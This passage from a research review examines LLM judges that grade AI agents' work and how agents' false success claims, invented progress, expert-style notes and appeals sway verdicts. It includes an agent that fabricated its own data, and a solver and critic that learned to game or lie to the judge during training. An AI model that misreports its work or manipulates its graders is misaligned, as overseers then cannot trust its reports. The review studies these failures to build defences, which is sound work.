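The account also contained information that the judges didn't use well. Advani trained simple word-counting programs to recognise false success from closing messages, and they reached an AUROC of about 0.83 to 0.85 on tasks they hadn't seen. The programs had an advantage because Advani had labelled the false successes partly by their wording, but in another test, removing the 30 most useful words and phrases hardly changed the result. An agent could also learn to avoid the telltale wording. Even so, the programs, which had learned how much weight to give these messages, did better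 than an LLM judge did with or without them, as the theory about ideal judges would suggest.

### Why the tests disagree

None of these studies varied the possible causes one at a time, but a comparison suggests which ones matter.

Whether the agent's account is true probably matters most. Ordinary messages had almost no effect on Li's judges, whereas false claims changed about a quarter of the verdicts in Advani's small test, and invented progress added 27 points to GPT-4o's false acceptance rate in *Gaming the Judge*. But ordinary accounts can also mislead judges, as the plain justifications in the study by Cai and colleagues made them accept more wrong answers.

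The amount of text also matters. A web agent writes reasoning at every step, which can explain or misdescribe dozens of actions, while a coding agent's closing message is a single summary. This difference could explain why removing the reasoning lowered o4-mini's recall by about 13 points, while adding the closing message changed the recall of Li's judges by less than half a point.

Tasks also differ in how easily the judge can read the work itself. A patch shows the exact code the agent changed, so a summary adds little. Screenshots and numbered clicks are harder to follow, so a judge may rely on the agent's description of them and trust it too readily.

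Li's judges were also mostly newer models. GPT-5 mini was a judge in both studies and among the more resistant ones in *Gaming the Judge*. Li's result might have been different with a more easily persuaded judge, such as GPT-4o.

### How common misleading accounts have to be

Whether to withhold the agent's account therefore depends on both the judge and how often such accounts mislead. An example with a hypothetical judge shows how to find the rate of misleading accounts at which withholding them neither helps nor hurts.

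| | Recall | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| With an ordinary account | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| With a misleading account of a failed run | not applicable | 0.45 |
| Without the account | 0.72 | 0.15 |

Let m be the share of failed runs that come with misleading accounts. Using recall minus false acceptance as the score:

With the account: 0.85 − [0.20(1 − m) + 0.45m] = 0.65 − 0.25m

Without it: 0.72 − 0.15 = 0.57

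The two are equal when m = 0.08 / 0.25 = 0.32. Withholding the account is better when more than 32% of failed runs have misleading accounts. At exactly 32%, a judge that reads the accounts passes 85 of every 100 successful runs and 28 of every 100 failed ones, while a judge that doesn't see them passes 72 and 15. The difference is 57 in both cases.

This score weights recall and false acceptance equally. For a developer who wants the most correct verdicts overall, the choice also depends on how often agents succeed. If two-thirds of runs succeed, withholding the account produces more correct verdicts only when more than 84% of failed runs have misleading accounts. If one-third succeed, the threshold drops to 6%, because there are twice as many failures to catch as successes to recognise. The threshold is also 6% for a developer who has equal numbers of successes and failures but considers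 passing a bad run twice as bad as rejecting a good one.

The rates published in *Gaming the Judge* allow a rough version of this calculation for real judges, again assuming that removing the reasoning left precision unchanged. If GPT-4o lost 13 points of recall, as o4-mini did, its break-even share would also be about 32%. o4-mini has no break-even point, because invented progress raised its false acceptance rate by only 7.5 points. By this measure, it would do better with the reasoning even if every failed run contained invented progress. Withholding the reasoning therefore makes more sense for a judge that is easily persuaded, provided it can still understand the actions.

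Advani's figures suggest that false claims can be common enough to matter. Of the failed runs, 45% in airline tasks and 48% in retail tasks ended with a false claim, compared with only 3% in telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result independently. These percentages aren't direct estimates of m, because many false claims may raise false acceptance by far less than the 25 points assumed here.

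Training can also raise the share. In the earlier worked example, persuasive wrong answers grew from 5% of the model's output to 59% in three updates. A developer who measured m only before training could soon have the wrong policy.

### Removing evidence by mistake

The break-even calculation assumes that the judge loses only the agent's account. But a log may store tool results and the agent's comments in the same messages, and a summary may replace both.

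*Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* measured the effect of removing evidence too. Seven models judged several versions of the same runs, which came from four benchmarks. One version merged several low-level steps into a single action. Another hid a helper agent's work and showed only the result it returned. A third replaced the earlier history with a marker.

Of the verdicts that were correct with the full record, about 31% became wrong when steps were merged, about 31% when the helper's work was hidden, and 20% when the history was cut. Restoring the missing material corrected 85.5% of the verdicts that had become wrong, but 5.2% of those that had stayed correct then became wrong. These figures count only verdicts that started out correct, so they leave out any wrong verdicts that became right when the judge saw less.

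When merging steps undid a correct verdict, the new verdict was either wrong or missing. Judges that gave a verdict directly more often got it wrong, while judges that first had to identify their evidence more often declined to decide. With Gemini 3.7 Flash on one benchmark, merging steps undid 18% of correct verdicts from the direct method and 33% from the evidence-based one. The lower rate doesn't make the direct method safer, because a wrong verdict may go unnoticed, while a missing one can send the run to a human reviewer.

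The hidden material could include reasoning as well as tool results, so we can't tell from this study how much each contributed to the loss. But the loss was large compared with the tiny effect of the closing message in Li's experiment, which is a reason to delete the agent's account selectively. A developer who can't separate a tool's output from the agent's comments on it may do less harm by leaving both in.

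### Tests of atomic claims without the account

In the direct tests of withholding, the judge saw the work with some text removed and gave a verdict on the whole run, answer or patch. None of these tests broke the work into atomic claims.

| Study | What the researchers removed | Whether the judge received atomic claims |
|---|---|---|
| *Gaming the Judge* | The reasoning at every step | No |
| Tu and colleagues | The reasoning before the answer | No |
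| Li | The closing message | No |
| Advani | The closing message, or all the agent's prose | No |
| Sanayei and colleagues | The isolated check, or the tools for searching the trajectory | Yes |

Sanayei and colleagues supplied atomic claims but, like Sun and colleagues, didn't measure the effect of hiding the account. Several searches of recent papers found no study that tested both changes together, though one may exist.

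Such a study would need four versions of the same judge. Two would grade the whole run, one with the agent's account and one without it, and two would grade atomic claims, again with and without the account. All four would need the same evidence, and the claims would have to come from the user's request so that the account couldn't influence them. The runs should include honest and misleading accounts in known proportions, because a test with only honest accounts would measure what is lost by withholding them but miss most of what is gained.

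## Errors that survive when the judge sees claims and evidence

Even a judge that checks each claim against genuine evidence and never reads the agent's account can return the wrong verdict. The table shows where errors can enter, using the earlier example of an agent that had to repair the March export of orders.

| Where the error enters | Example in the export task |
|---|---|
| Between the claims and the conclusion | Every March order is in the file, but the accounting program can't open it |
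| The choice of claims | The agent overwrote the February file, and nobody wrote a claim about February |
| The evidence | The judge sees the one test that passed and none of the four that failed |
| The reading of the evidence | The log records 106 skipped rows, and the judge overlooks them |
| Outside cues | A note in the judge's instructions mentions that a reviewer has already approved the run |
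| After the verdict | The agent objects to a correct rejection, and the judge gives way |

### True claims that don't establish the conclusion

In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave open models 300 claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. Each claim came with a packet of short passages, some collected for that claim and some for other claims. The models couldn't search for more.

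One claim stated that two named men had received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. A passage confirmed the jail sentences but didn't name the men. Qwen 3.5 9B, the smallest judge, accepted the claim, as the fact-checkers had. The larger Qwen 3.5 27B judged the information insufficient because nothing in the packet linked those names to the event.

The larger model's answer was defensible, since the passage could be about two other men. But the model was just as strict with other claims and left undecided 59 of the 105 that the fact-checkers considered supported. It got 156 of the 300 claims right, compared with 186 for the smaller model. The researchers had developed the prompt with the smaller model, so a different prompt might have narrowed the gap.

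A system can separately check whether the accepted claims together establish the conclusion, as EvidenceLoop and SAURON do. Somebody still has to decide how large a gap the check should tolerate, and a fixed rule can get this wrong too. Pavlíček and colleagues also tested a system they call a Tribunal, in which two models quote passages for or against a claim and a program confirms that the quotations exist. An auditing model then judges what each quotation shows, without knowing how the first two models interpreted it. Fixed rules turn the accepted findings into a verdict.

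One claim put tourism at 24% of Kenya's GDP, while three passages gave figures between 8% and 11%. In one version of the Tribunal, the auditor agreed that the passages refuted the claim. But a rule required any period used in a numerical comparison to appear in the claim, and this one mentioned none, so the Tribunal didn't decide. The other five versions didn't decide either, although three single judges had refuted the claim.

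For an agent's task, it may be easier to make the conclusion itself checkable. A judge has less to infer from "the accounting program opens the file and loads every order" than from five claims about the file's contents. This works for an export, but no program can test a conclusion such as "the report explains the overspending".

### A damaging fact that never becomes a claim

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but instead built its own tables with 12 invented employees and analysed those. Its output was well formed and it applied the right rules for classifying employees, so a judge would have passed claims about either.

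The judge in this study could query the database. In one run, it counted the rows in the original tables, found 240,124 current salaries and rated the work 25% complete. In another run, after reading a false note that the work was complete, it did not query the original tables and rated the work 95% complete. It flagged as a minor concern that the agent seemed to have created its own data.

Checking a claim taken from the user's request, such as "the analysis covers every current employee in the original database", would have required the missing comparison. Without such a claim, the judge catches the error only if it searches far enough. A judge that is free to explore can find a problem that no claim-writer foresaw, as happened in the first run, but it can also stop too early.

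The claim would also need to identify the exact table, because the original salaries were in "salary" and the agent had named its own table "salaries". A checker that counted rows in "salaries" by mistake would get a valid count, but not of the original data.

### Evidence that is missing, one-sided or altered

A judge should leave a claim undecided if the relevant evidence is missing. To test whether judges do this, Pavlíček and colleagues removed the passages collected for each claim and left only those written for other claims.

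| System | Claims decided without the relevant evidence, out of 300 | Decisions that matched the fact-checkers' label |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B as a single judge | 43 | 27 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B as a single judge | 21 | 17 |
| Tribunal with the 9B model in every role | 38 | 28 |
| Tribunal with the 27B model as auditor | 25 | 19 |

Some of these decisions may have been reasonable, because a passage written for one claim can be relevant to another. The models may also have relied on answers learned in training. But the Tribunal had to cite a quotation for every decision, and at least one of those quotations was irrelevant.

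The claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. One passage, about an unrelated news story, traced a statement to "a prank website called React 365". Two models quoted this as evidence against the claim and the 9B auditor agreed, so the Tribunal judged the claim refuted. The program had confirmed that the quotation existed, but it couldn't check whether the passage was about the same statement.

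Keeping each passage's source and subject attached to it might prevent this kind of mistake. Using the 27B model as auditor also helped in this case, and reduced the number of unsupported decisions from 38 to 25. However, with the larger auditor, the Tribunal correctly confirmed only 47 of the 105 supported claims, compared with 69 with the smaller one. The larger auditor decided less often whether or not the relevant evidence was present, so it may not have been much better at recognising when evidence was missing.

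One-sided evidence is harder for a judge to notice, because nothing in it looks wrong. Having a program fetch the record, as described earlier, helps only if the tools recorded everything that matters.

None of the six studies in this section altered the evidence to see whether judges would notice. EvidenceLoop saves tool outputs where the agent can't edit them, but that wouldn't have helped with the table of 12 employees, because the agent had written the table itself.

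### Sound evidence that the judge misreads

More evidence doesn't help if the judge overlooks what it already has. In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 300 agent tasks and graded them with program checks and an LLM judge. The programs compared the agent's actions with lists of forbidden ones. The researchers then tried a single LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, on more than 2,000 runs, giving it the full transcript, including every tool call, and the code of the grading programs.

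This judge missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the mixed system had found, and 15 of 118 cases in which an agent had handled a technical failure badly. It hadn't seen the audit logs, which record the agent's requests to each service. When Ye and colleagues added the full logs, the judge still missed the same 12 violations and raised two false alarms.

SAURON improved greatly when it could search the trajectory, but without it, SAURON had lacked the evidence it needed. The judge in *Claw-Eval* could already see the tool calls, so the logs probably repeated much of what it had overlooked. The judge also sometimes explained away the agent's actions.

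The sample of 27 violations is small, and the mixed system's own findings served as the answer key. But human reviewers who did not know which system had produced each verdict supported the comparison.

Programs should check exact rules. A program can reliably compare a recipient's address with a list of approved ones, while a language model may skip the comparison or excuse a mismatch. But only 86 of the 300 tasks had rules about forbidden actions that a program could apply. The rest of the grading needed other checks, including an LLM judge for open-ended questions.

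Repeating the judgment can correct some misreadings. Pavlíček and colleagues asked the 9B judge about each claim five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and took the majority verdict. The majority verdict was right on 196 claims, compared with 186 before. Letting the Tribunal's decisions replace the judge's got 195 right, though it also overturned seven correct verdicts.

Using judges from different developers may not make their errors independent. Qwen 3.5 27B and Google's Gemma 4 31B were both wrong on 124 claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. The two Qwen models' errors were less similar, even though the models come from the same family. Developers who want judges with different weaknesses therefore need to measure the judges' errors on the same cases.

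### A note that overturns correct verdicts

A judge can also read the evidence correctly and then give more weight to someone else's opinion. In the main experiment of *Grounded but Not Immune*, four judges could read the trajectory, run code, inspect files and query databases. Each judged about 980 runs three times, and Brown and colleagues took the majority verdict. They then repeated the test with one added sentence about a domain expert who had supposedly reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. Separate checks supplied the true outcome.

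The first column of figures below comes from the published counts. The last column shows accuracy if a false note accompanied every run that the judge had assessed correctly.

| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned | Accuracy without the note | Accuracy with false notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38% | 76.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28% | 70.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24% | 72.1% | 54.9% |
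| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 74.7% | 66.8% |

Opus was the most accurate judge without the notes and the least accurate with them. Sonnet may look more resistant to the notes than it is, because most of the cases came from two of the five datasets, and Sonnet had also produced the runs in those two. On the other three datasets, the notes overturned 21% of Sonnet's correct verdicts.

In one case, an agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived and met the requirements. When the judge also saw a note giving an expert's opinion, it confirmed this again but failed the run, listing the opinion as evidence and writing that it deferred to the expert.

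A panel of three models compared each reversed verdict with the judge's original run. According to the panel, in 67% of Sonnet's reversals and 75% of Opus's, the judge investigated much as before and reached the correct conclusion, then reversed it to match the note. More evidence is unlikely to correct that error. The two open models more often stopped investigating early or invented a reason for the new verdict.

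The wording of the note mattered a lot. Sonnet was asked to mark which types of error a failed run contained. When a note asserted that every listed type was present, Sonnet marked 46% to 65% of the types it had previously left unmarked. When the note only asked it to check for them, it marked 22% to 24%. Even a hedged remark from someone who had "only skimmed" the run overturned 11% of correct verdicts on average.

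The note had roughly half as much effect when it appeared as a message in the agent's trajectory instead of in the judge's instructions. This fits Li's finding that agents' ordinary closing messages barely changed verdicts, though Li's messages were not false reviews. A developer who hides the agent's account but leaves an old reviewer's opinion in the prompt may therefore remove the weaker influence and keep the stronger one.

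Brown and colleagues tried four remedies with Sonnet. Without a remedy, the rate of harmful changes (correct verdicts that became wrong) was 18%, and the rate of helpful changes (wrong verdicts that were corrected) was 30%.

| Remedy | Harmful changes | Helpful changes |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction not to defer to earlier opinions | 5% | 12% |
| Advice distilled from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
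| A requirement to cite evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| A second call that reviews "failure" verdicts | 16% | 29% |

These results are probably optimistic, because the researchers wrote the two most effective remedies knowing what kind of note the judge would see. Requiring citations barely reduced the harm, which suggests that citations alone may not make a judge reliable.

Leaving outside opinions out of the judge's input, as an isolated check does, would be safer, but it also removes useful warnings. Across all four judges, about a third of the helpful changes came from a new check that the note had prompted. A developer could keep some of that benefit by turning a warning into a neutral question, such as "Did all 200 records arrive?" Isolation doesn't remove every cue, because rubrics and claims can also hint at the expected answer.

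### Whether the cited evidence produced the verdict

A judge can cite the same evidence for opposite verdicts. In another of Brown and colleagues' cases, an agent had to identify five musical instruments at the Metropolitan Museum of Art. It called one a huqin, while the museum calls it an erhu, a member of the huqin family. Without a note, the judge treated this as close enough and passed the answer. After reading a note that the work was incomplete, the judge found the same fact and failed the answer because of it. The case was close, since the judge also failed the answer in one of its three runs without the note.

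A reader who saw only one of these explanations would have no reason to suspect that the note had affected it. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) proposes a test that compares explanations under different cues. The judges ranked two summaries of the same document, one by a language model and the other by an older program that extracts sentences. They saw the same texts each time, but with no labels, true labels, swapped labels or an impressive badge that carried no information. In another condition, they saw the swapped labels first and were then shown the true ones.

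If the judge relied only on the texts, neither its ranking nor its explanation should depend on the labels. The test also covers cases where the ranking stays the same but the explanation changes. It converts each explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculates:

difference = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

The result is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and 1 if they point in opposite directions. A large difference suggests the judge adjusted its reasons to suit the label. Tapwal and colleagues report substantial effects of this kind from false and uninformative labels.

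Their remedy, called Proof-Before-Preference, makes the judge write notes on each summary and cite passages from the source before it states a preference. The system then locks the notes, and the judge must score the summaries from them alone. They report that this made judges markedly less sensitive to labels. However, a judge that can see a label while it takes notes may choose passages that suit the label, and locking the notes would preserve that bias. Hiding the labels until the notes are locked would be safer.

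A judge can pass this test without using the evidence it cited. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer summary would give the same ranking whatever the labels were. A developer also needs to change the evidence so that the verdict should reverse, then check whether it does, much as Zhang did by swapping in wrong references.

### When the agent can contest the verdict

A developer may withhold the agent's account from the judge but let the agent reply to a rejection. The account then reaches the judge as an objection.

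Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested how much the timing of an argument matters. They had eight models answer multiple-choice questions and took cases where another model had given a different answer. The model either saw its own answer and the opposing argument side by side and chose between them, or received the opposing argument as a user's reply to its answer. They also tried a short reply that gave no reasons, such as "The answer should be C."

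| How the opposing answer arrived | Correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side with the original | 31% | 56% |
| As a reply, with full reasoning | 45% | 66% |
| As a reply, with no reasons | 76% | 93% |

All of the eight models except GPT-4o mini adopted the opposing answer more often when it came as a reply. The bare assertion changed the most answers but was the least selective. It corrected wrong answers only 17 points more often than it overturned right ones, compared with 25 points for the side-by-side comparison. These models are now fairly old, and they were defending their own answers rather than judging another agent's work.

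*Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) applied a similar test to judges. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each compared 100 pairs of responses to user requests. Repeating the question changed only two of the 200 verdicts, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. But arguing for the response the judge had rejected changed 49% of the verdicts, and an appeal to outside experts changed 74%.

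In a second test, they chose which response to argue for without regard to the judge's verdict, so about half the challenges agreed with it. The judges changed only 19.4% of their verdicts, moving away from the response being argued for about as often as towards it. The published figures imply that a challenge opposing the verdict reversed it about 18% of the time, far less than the 49% in the first test, so relying on the higher figure would be unwise. Either way, a judge that gives the same verdict when asked twice may still change it when someone objects.

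When judges reversed their decisions in the first test, their explanations changed too, overlapping with the originals by an average of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dutta and Moharir interpret this as justification after the fact. A judge that had found a real mistake might also write a new explanation, but 64% of the reversals that they could compare with human preferences moved away from the human choice.

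Appeals are especially risky because agents have no reason to contest a pass. Suppose a judge rejects 90 out of 100 failed runs, every rejected agent appeals, and 18% of the appeals succeed. About 16 more failed runs would pass, raising the false acceptance rate from 10% to about 26%.

Letting an agent argue repeatedly could make this worse. In one series of challenges to 59 verdicts, 10% differed from the original after an expression of doubt, 39% after an appeal to authority and 19% after an argument from evidence. Twenty-seven verdicts changed at least once, although many later changed back. A system that accepts the first "success" will keep reversals that wouldn't have lasted.

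The agent should therefore not be able to argue with the judge after a verdict. If the agent has new evidence, a program can retrieve it and send it to a new judge call with the claim and the earlier evidence, but without the previous verdict or the agent's objection. Kim and Khashabi similarly advise users who want to correct a model to start a new session and present the question as an evaluation.

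Each new call is still a retry, so the developer has to limit how many the agent can request. Closing the conversation also prevents some useful corrections. In Dutta and Moharir's first test, challenges reversed 54% of the verdicts that disagreed with human preferences and 45% of those that agreed. They suggest requiring a judge to identify a substantive error before it changes its verdict, but haven't tested this. The requirement may not be enough, since their judges readily wrote new justifications for the verdicts they had just reversed.

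## Defences that leave the agent's account in view

A mathematical proof consists of reasoning, so a judge that can't read the reasoning has nothing to check. Diagnoses and design choices also depend on reasoning. In the export task, the agent had to infer why the export failed, and its answer makes sense only if it lays out the facts behind it. For such work, a developer has to show the judge the agent's argument and find some other way to keep the judge from accepting a bad one.

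### Warnings, rubrics and extra computation

The easiest defence to implement is an instruction in the judge's prompt. *Gaming the Judge* tested a prompt that told the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning and to base its verdict on the user's goal, the recorded actions and the screenshots. The table shows how much invented progress raised false acceptance under each prompt.

| Judge | Standard prompt | With the warning |
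|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| GPT-4o | 27 points | 18 points |
| Pixtral-12B | 36 points | 32 points |

The warning removed more than half of the effect for the two judges that were already hard to mislead, a third for GPT-4o, and only a ninth for Pixtral-12B, the judge that was easiest to mislead.

Warnings also make judges reject good work. Recall fell by 10 to 20 points when the researchers used a strong warning or removed the reasoning. Suppose the warning lowers GPT-4o's recall by 10 points, and the judge is scored by recall minus false acceptance, as in the earlier break-even example. Catching invented progress recovers at most 9 of those points, and only if every failed run contains invented progress. The warning is then worth using only if it also lowers false acceptance on ordinary runs. If it lowered that rate by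 5 points, it would be worth using once 56% of failed runs had misleading accounts.

The researchers also tried a rubric, using WebJudge's method, in which the judge first lists the key points a run must meet and then grades the run against them. This helped some judges, but less consistently than the warning, and several still had rises of more than 10 points. A list of key points makes it harder for an agent to redefine the task. But the judge still reads the agent's account when it decides whether a point is met, so a false statement about the check-in date can still mislead it.

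With majority voting, GPT-4o judged each run several times and the most common verdict counted. Invented progress raised the share of failed runs that GPT-4o passed by about 93% with four votes and 84% with 32. These must be relative increases, because GPT-4o already passed 29% of failed runs without invented progress, so the share could rise by at most 71 percentage points. From that starting rate, the extra votes reduced the rise from about 27 points to 24, much less than the warning did. The votes probably shared most of their errors, as repeated calls to one model often do.

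Longer reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4 somewhat more. Raising its reasoning limit from 1,000 tokens (word fragments) to 8,000 cut the effect of invented progress from roughly 36% to 22%, again probably in relative terms. For accounts that only sounded confident, the effect fell from 23% to 12% at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. The benefit shrank at larger limits.

### Training the judge on misleading examples

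A developer can also train a judge to reject the kind of text that fools it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* for judges that compare a response with a reference answer. Such judges had sometimes passed responses that contained no answer.

The researchers started from 160,000 graded examples. They took 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o mini answer them and kept only the first sentence of each response, which usually introduces a solution without giving one. They labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to the training set. The table compares three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter judge on empty responses that were not in the training data.

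| Version of the judge | Average false acceptance | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| No training as a judge | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Trained on the 160,000 ordinary examples | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Trained on the ordinary examples and the 20,000 fragments | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Ordinary training produced most of the improvement, and the fragments mainly fixed the worst cases. On VerifyBench, a test of judges that use reference answers, accuracy was 95.0% without the fragments and 94.5% with them. On a harder version it rose from 82.5% to 84.4%, which suggests that the judge hadn't simply become stricter.

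Extra computation helped less reliably here than in *Gaming the Judge*. When the judges reasoned before answering and took a majority of five verdicts, the average false acceptance rate fell from 67% to 51% for a 72-billion-parameter model but rose from 13% to 40% for the 7-billion-parameter one.

Hiding the question from the judge sometimes reduced the number of empty responses it passed. On school mathematics problems, the 72-billion-parameter judge passed 88% of the empty responses when it saw the question, and none when it saw only the response and the reference. On general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62% to 50%, and Zhao and colleagues warn that a judge often needs to see the question for this type of problem.

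An empty response is much easier to recognise than a false account of progress, so these results don't show that training would protect a judge against persuasion. *Gaming the Judge* suggests training judges on manipulated reasoning but leaves it to future work. The training set would also need honest accounts of successful runs, or the judge could learn to fail any run that reports progress. An agent trained against the finished judge can still discover tricks the examples didn't cover.

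### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

In a debate, an opposing model argues against the answer before the judge decides. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training models this way in 2018. Unlike a fixed warning or training set, the opponent can adapt its objections to each answer.

Several early experiments used reading comprehension. In the setup described in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, two debaters know a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge hasn't read the story, but the debaters can show the judge certified quotations from it. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single adviser argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

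This is a partial form of the claims-with-evidence view. The judge doesn't have to take a debater's word for the quotations, but the debaters choose them, and the judge also reads the arguments around them.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that training debaters to win made the judge about 4 percentage points more accurate, but training consultants to win brought no such gain. When two consultants argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments, however, the judge reached 77% accuracy, close to its accuracy in debates. In debates, the judge therefore seems to have gained more from the information the two sides supplied than from their refutations of each other.

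Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that, in earlier experiments, debate's advantage over consultancy shrank when the judge could read the passage under discussion.

### Training a solver against a critic

Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tests debate during reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an LLM judge supplies the rewards. The tasks were competition mathematics problems from a private set, shown in full. Each has a known final answer, which the researchers used to measure accuracy but not to reward the debaters.

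One model, of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, learned to play both solver and critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solves about two-thirds of the problems by itself and did not change during training. A debate has four steps:

1. The solver reasons in private, then writes a solution.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, reasons in private, then writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
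3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides eight times whether the final answer is right.
4. The solver's reward, r, is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r. If six of the eight verdicts favour the solver, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

The judge never sees either side's private reasoning, so this design is compatible with OpenAI's guideline that graders shouldn't read it. After training, the developer uses only the solver's first response and no longer needs the critic.

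The baseline leaves out the critic. Another run rewards the solver for matching the known answers, which shows roughly how well the model could do with a perfect judge of final answers.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Stays about level |
| Known answers | 77.3% | Stays about level |

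The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the other two: (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45. The researchers consider it more important that accuracy didn't fall than that it rose by 2 points. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so they can't know when to stop training.

To track the judge, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance:

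MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Here TP and FN count the right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN count the wrong answers that it accepts and rejects. The made-up judge in the first section, with TP = 102, FN = 18, FP = 20 and TN = 60, has an MCC of 0.60. In the baseline, the judge's MCC fell steadily while the solver's rewards rose, but with a critic the MCC stayed stable for much longer.

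The critic also prevented the impersonation mentioned earlier, which appeared in about 90% of the baseline's solutions by the time training was 30% complete. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In the debates, the solver still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

The results come from three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with known answers. The paper gives a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher, but acknowledges that this figure is too high because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The debate runs also used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver's first response. The solver had therefore been trained less by any given step, which could explain part of the delay in reward hacking. The three baseline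 runs differed only in their random seeds, so they don't show how a baseline trained more slowly would have done.

The study also measured only final answers. The judge was instructed to decide based on the number, which a solution can get right through a faulty argument. So the experiment doesn't show that debate makes a judge better at grading proofs, although debate is an obvious candidate for that task.

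### What the critic learned

The critic also learned to persuade the judge. Late in training it rarely confirmed that a solution was right, even when instructed to confirm correct ones. It identified real gaps, but also flagged ambiguous wording in the problems. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques grew long, it won on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The word limit prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error.

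In a further test, the researchers turned off the judge's reasoning and limited the judge to fewer than 50 words. The critic then often invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply improved the judge's verdicts and raised the solver's accuracy to nearly the level reached with the normal judge and a single critique. With the normal judge, the reply made no difference.

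DeepMind's team doesn't mind if the critic lies, provided the solver's first response improves. This is reasonable for training, but a developer who uses a debate to check a particular piece of work needs an accurate verdict. The team also warns that a debate gives a reliable signal only if both sides try to win. Two models that were already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge.

Two simpler remedies did worse than the baseline. One had the judge compare two solutions, and the solver exploited this faster. The other made the solver write in short numbered steps so that the judge could check each one. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster, perhaps because the format left the solver less capacity for the mathematics. This result is a reason to be cautious about having agents write their work as a list of small claims, although the judge in this test still read all the steps together.

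### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues studied debate without training. A stronger model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a second instance of that model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged. In the comparison condition, the proposer argued for its answer with no critic.

The critic lowered the false acceptance rate by 7.3 to 10.0 points in three of five model pairings and had no measurable effect in the other two. In the three where it helped, the judge rejected right answers about as often as before, so the judge had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones rather than just rejecting more answers.

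Two conditions separated these groups. The critic had to be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's objection instead of summarising it. When gpt-oss-20B judged alone, reviewers found that it did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic in the transcript, that share fell to between 16% and 31%. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can test for both conditions on sample tasks before relying on a critic.

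One critique was enough. In the pairings where debate helped, adding a round of rebuttals left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged.

The same researchers' June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, reports that debate helps only if the judge is above a certain level of ability. This seems to conflict with DeepMind's result, where the weakened judge gained most from an extra turn. But that judge was a fairly capable model that couldn't reason at length, so it may still have been able to follow a good objection.

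It is less clear whether the critic needs training. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, critics that did not learn alongside the solver did no better than having no critic. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) found that an untrained critic did help. It imitated training with a method that uses less compute, generating many solutions and favouring those the judge scored highest. On programming problems, selecting solutions this way lowered accuracy, and adding an untrained critic reversed the decline. Selecting the strongest critiques as well brought no measurable further improvement.

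The test covered only 28 questions, each of which needed about 52,500 model calls and cost about $500 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also treated each question separately, so it couldn't show a solver learning one trick that works on every question. DeepMind's experiments with a smaller training set suggest that such tricks carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. A trained critic may therefore matter more in real training than Arcadia Alignment's test suggests.

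### Checking the facts and debating the inference

A diagnosis contains both facts and an inference, and a developer can treat them differently. Suppose the agent argues that the export failed because the date format changed on 1 March and the old script couldn't read the new format. Isolated checks can establish when the format changed and whether the script can read it without using the agent's argument.

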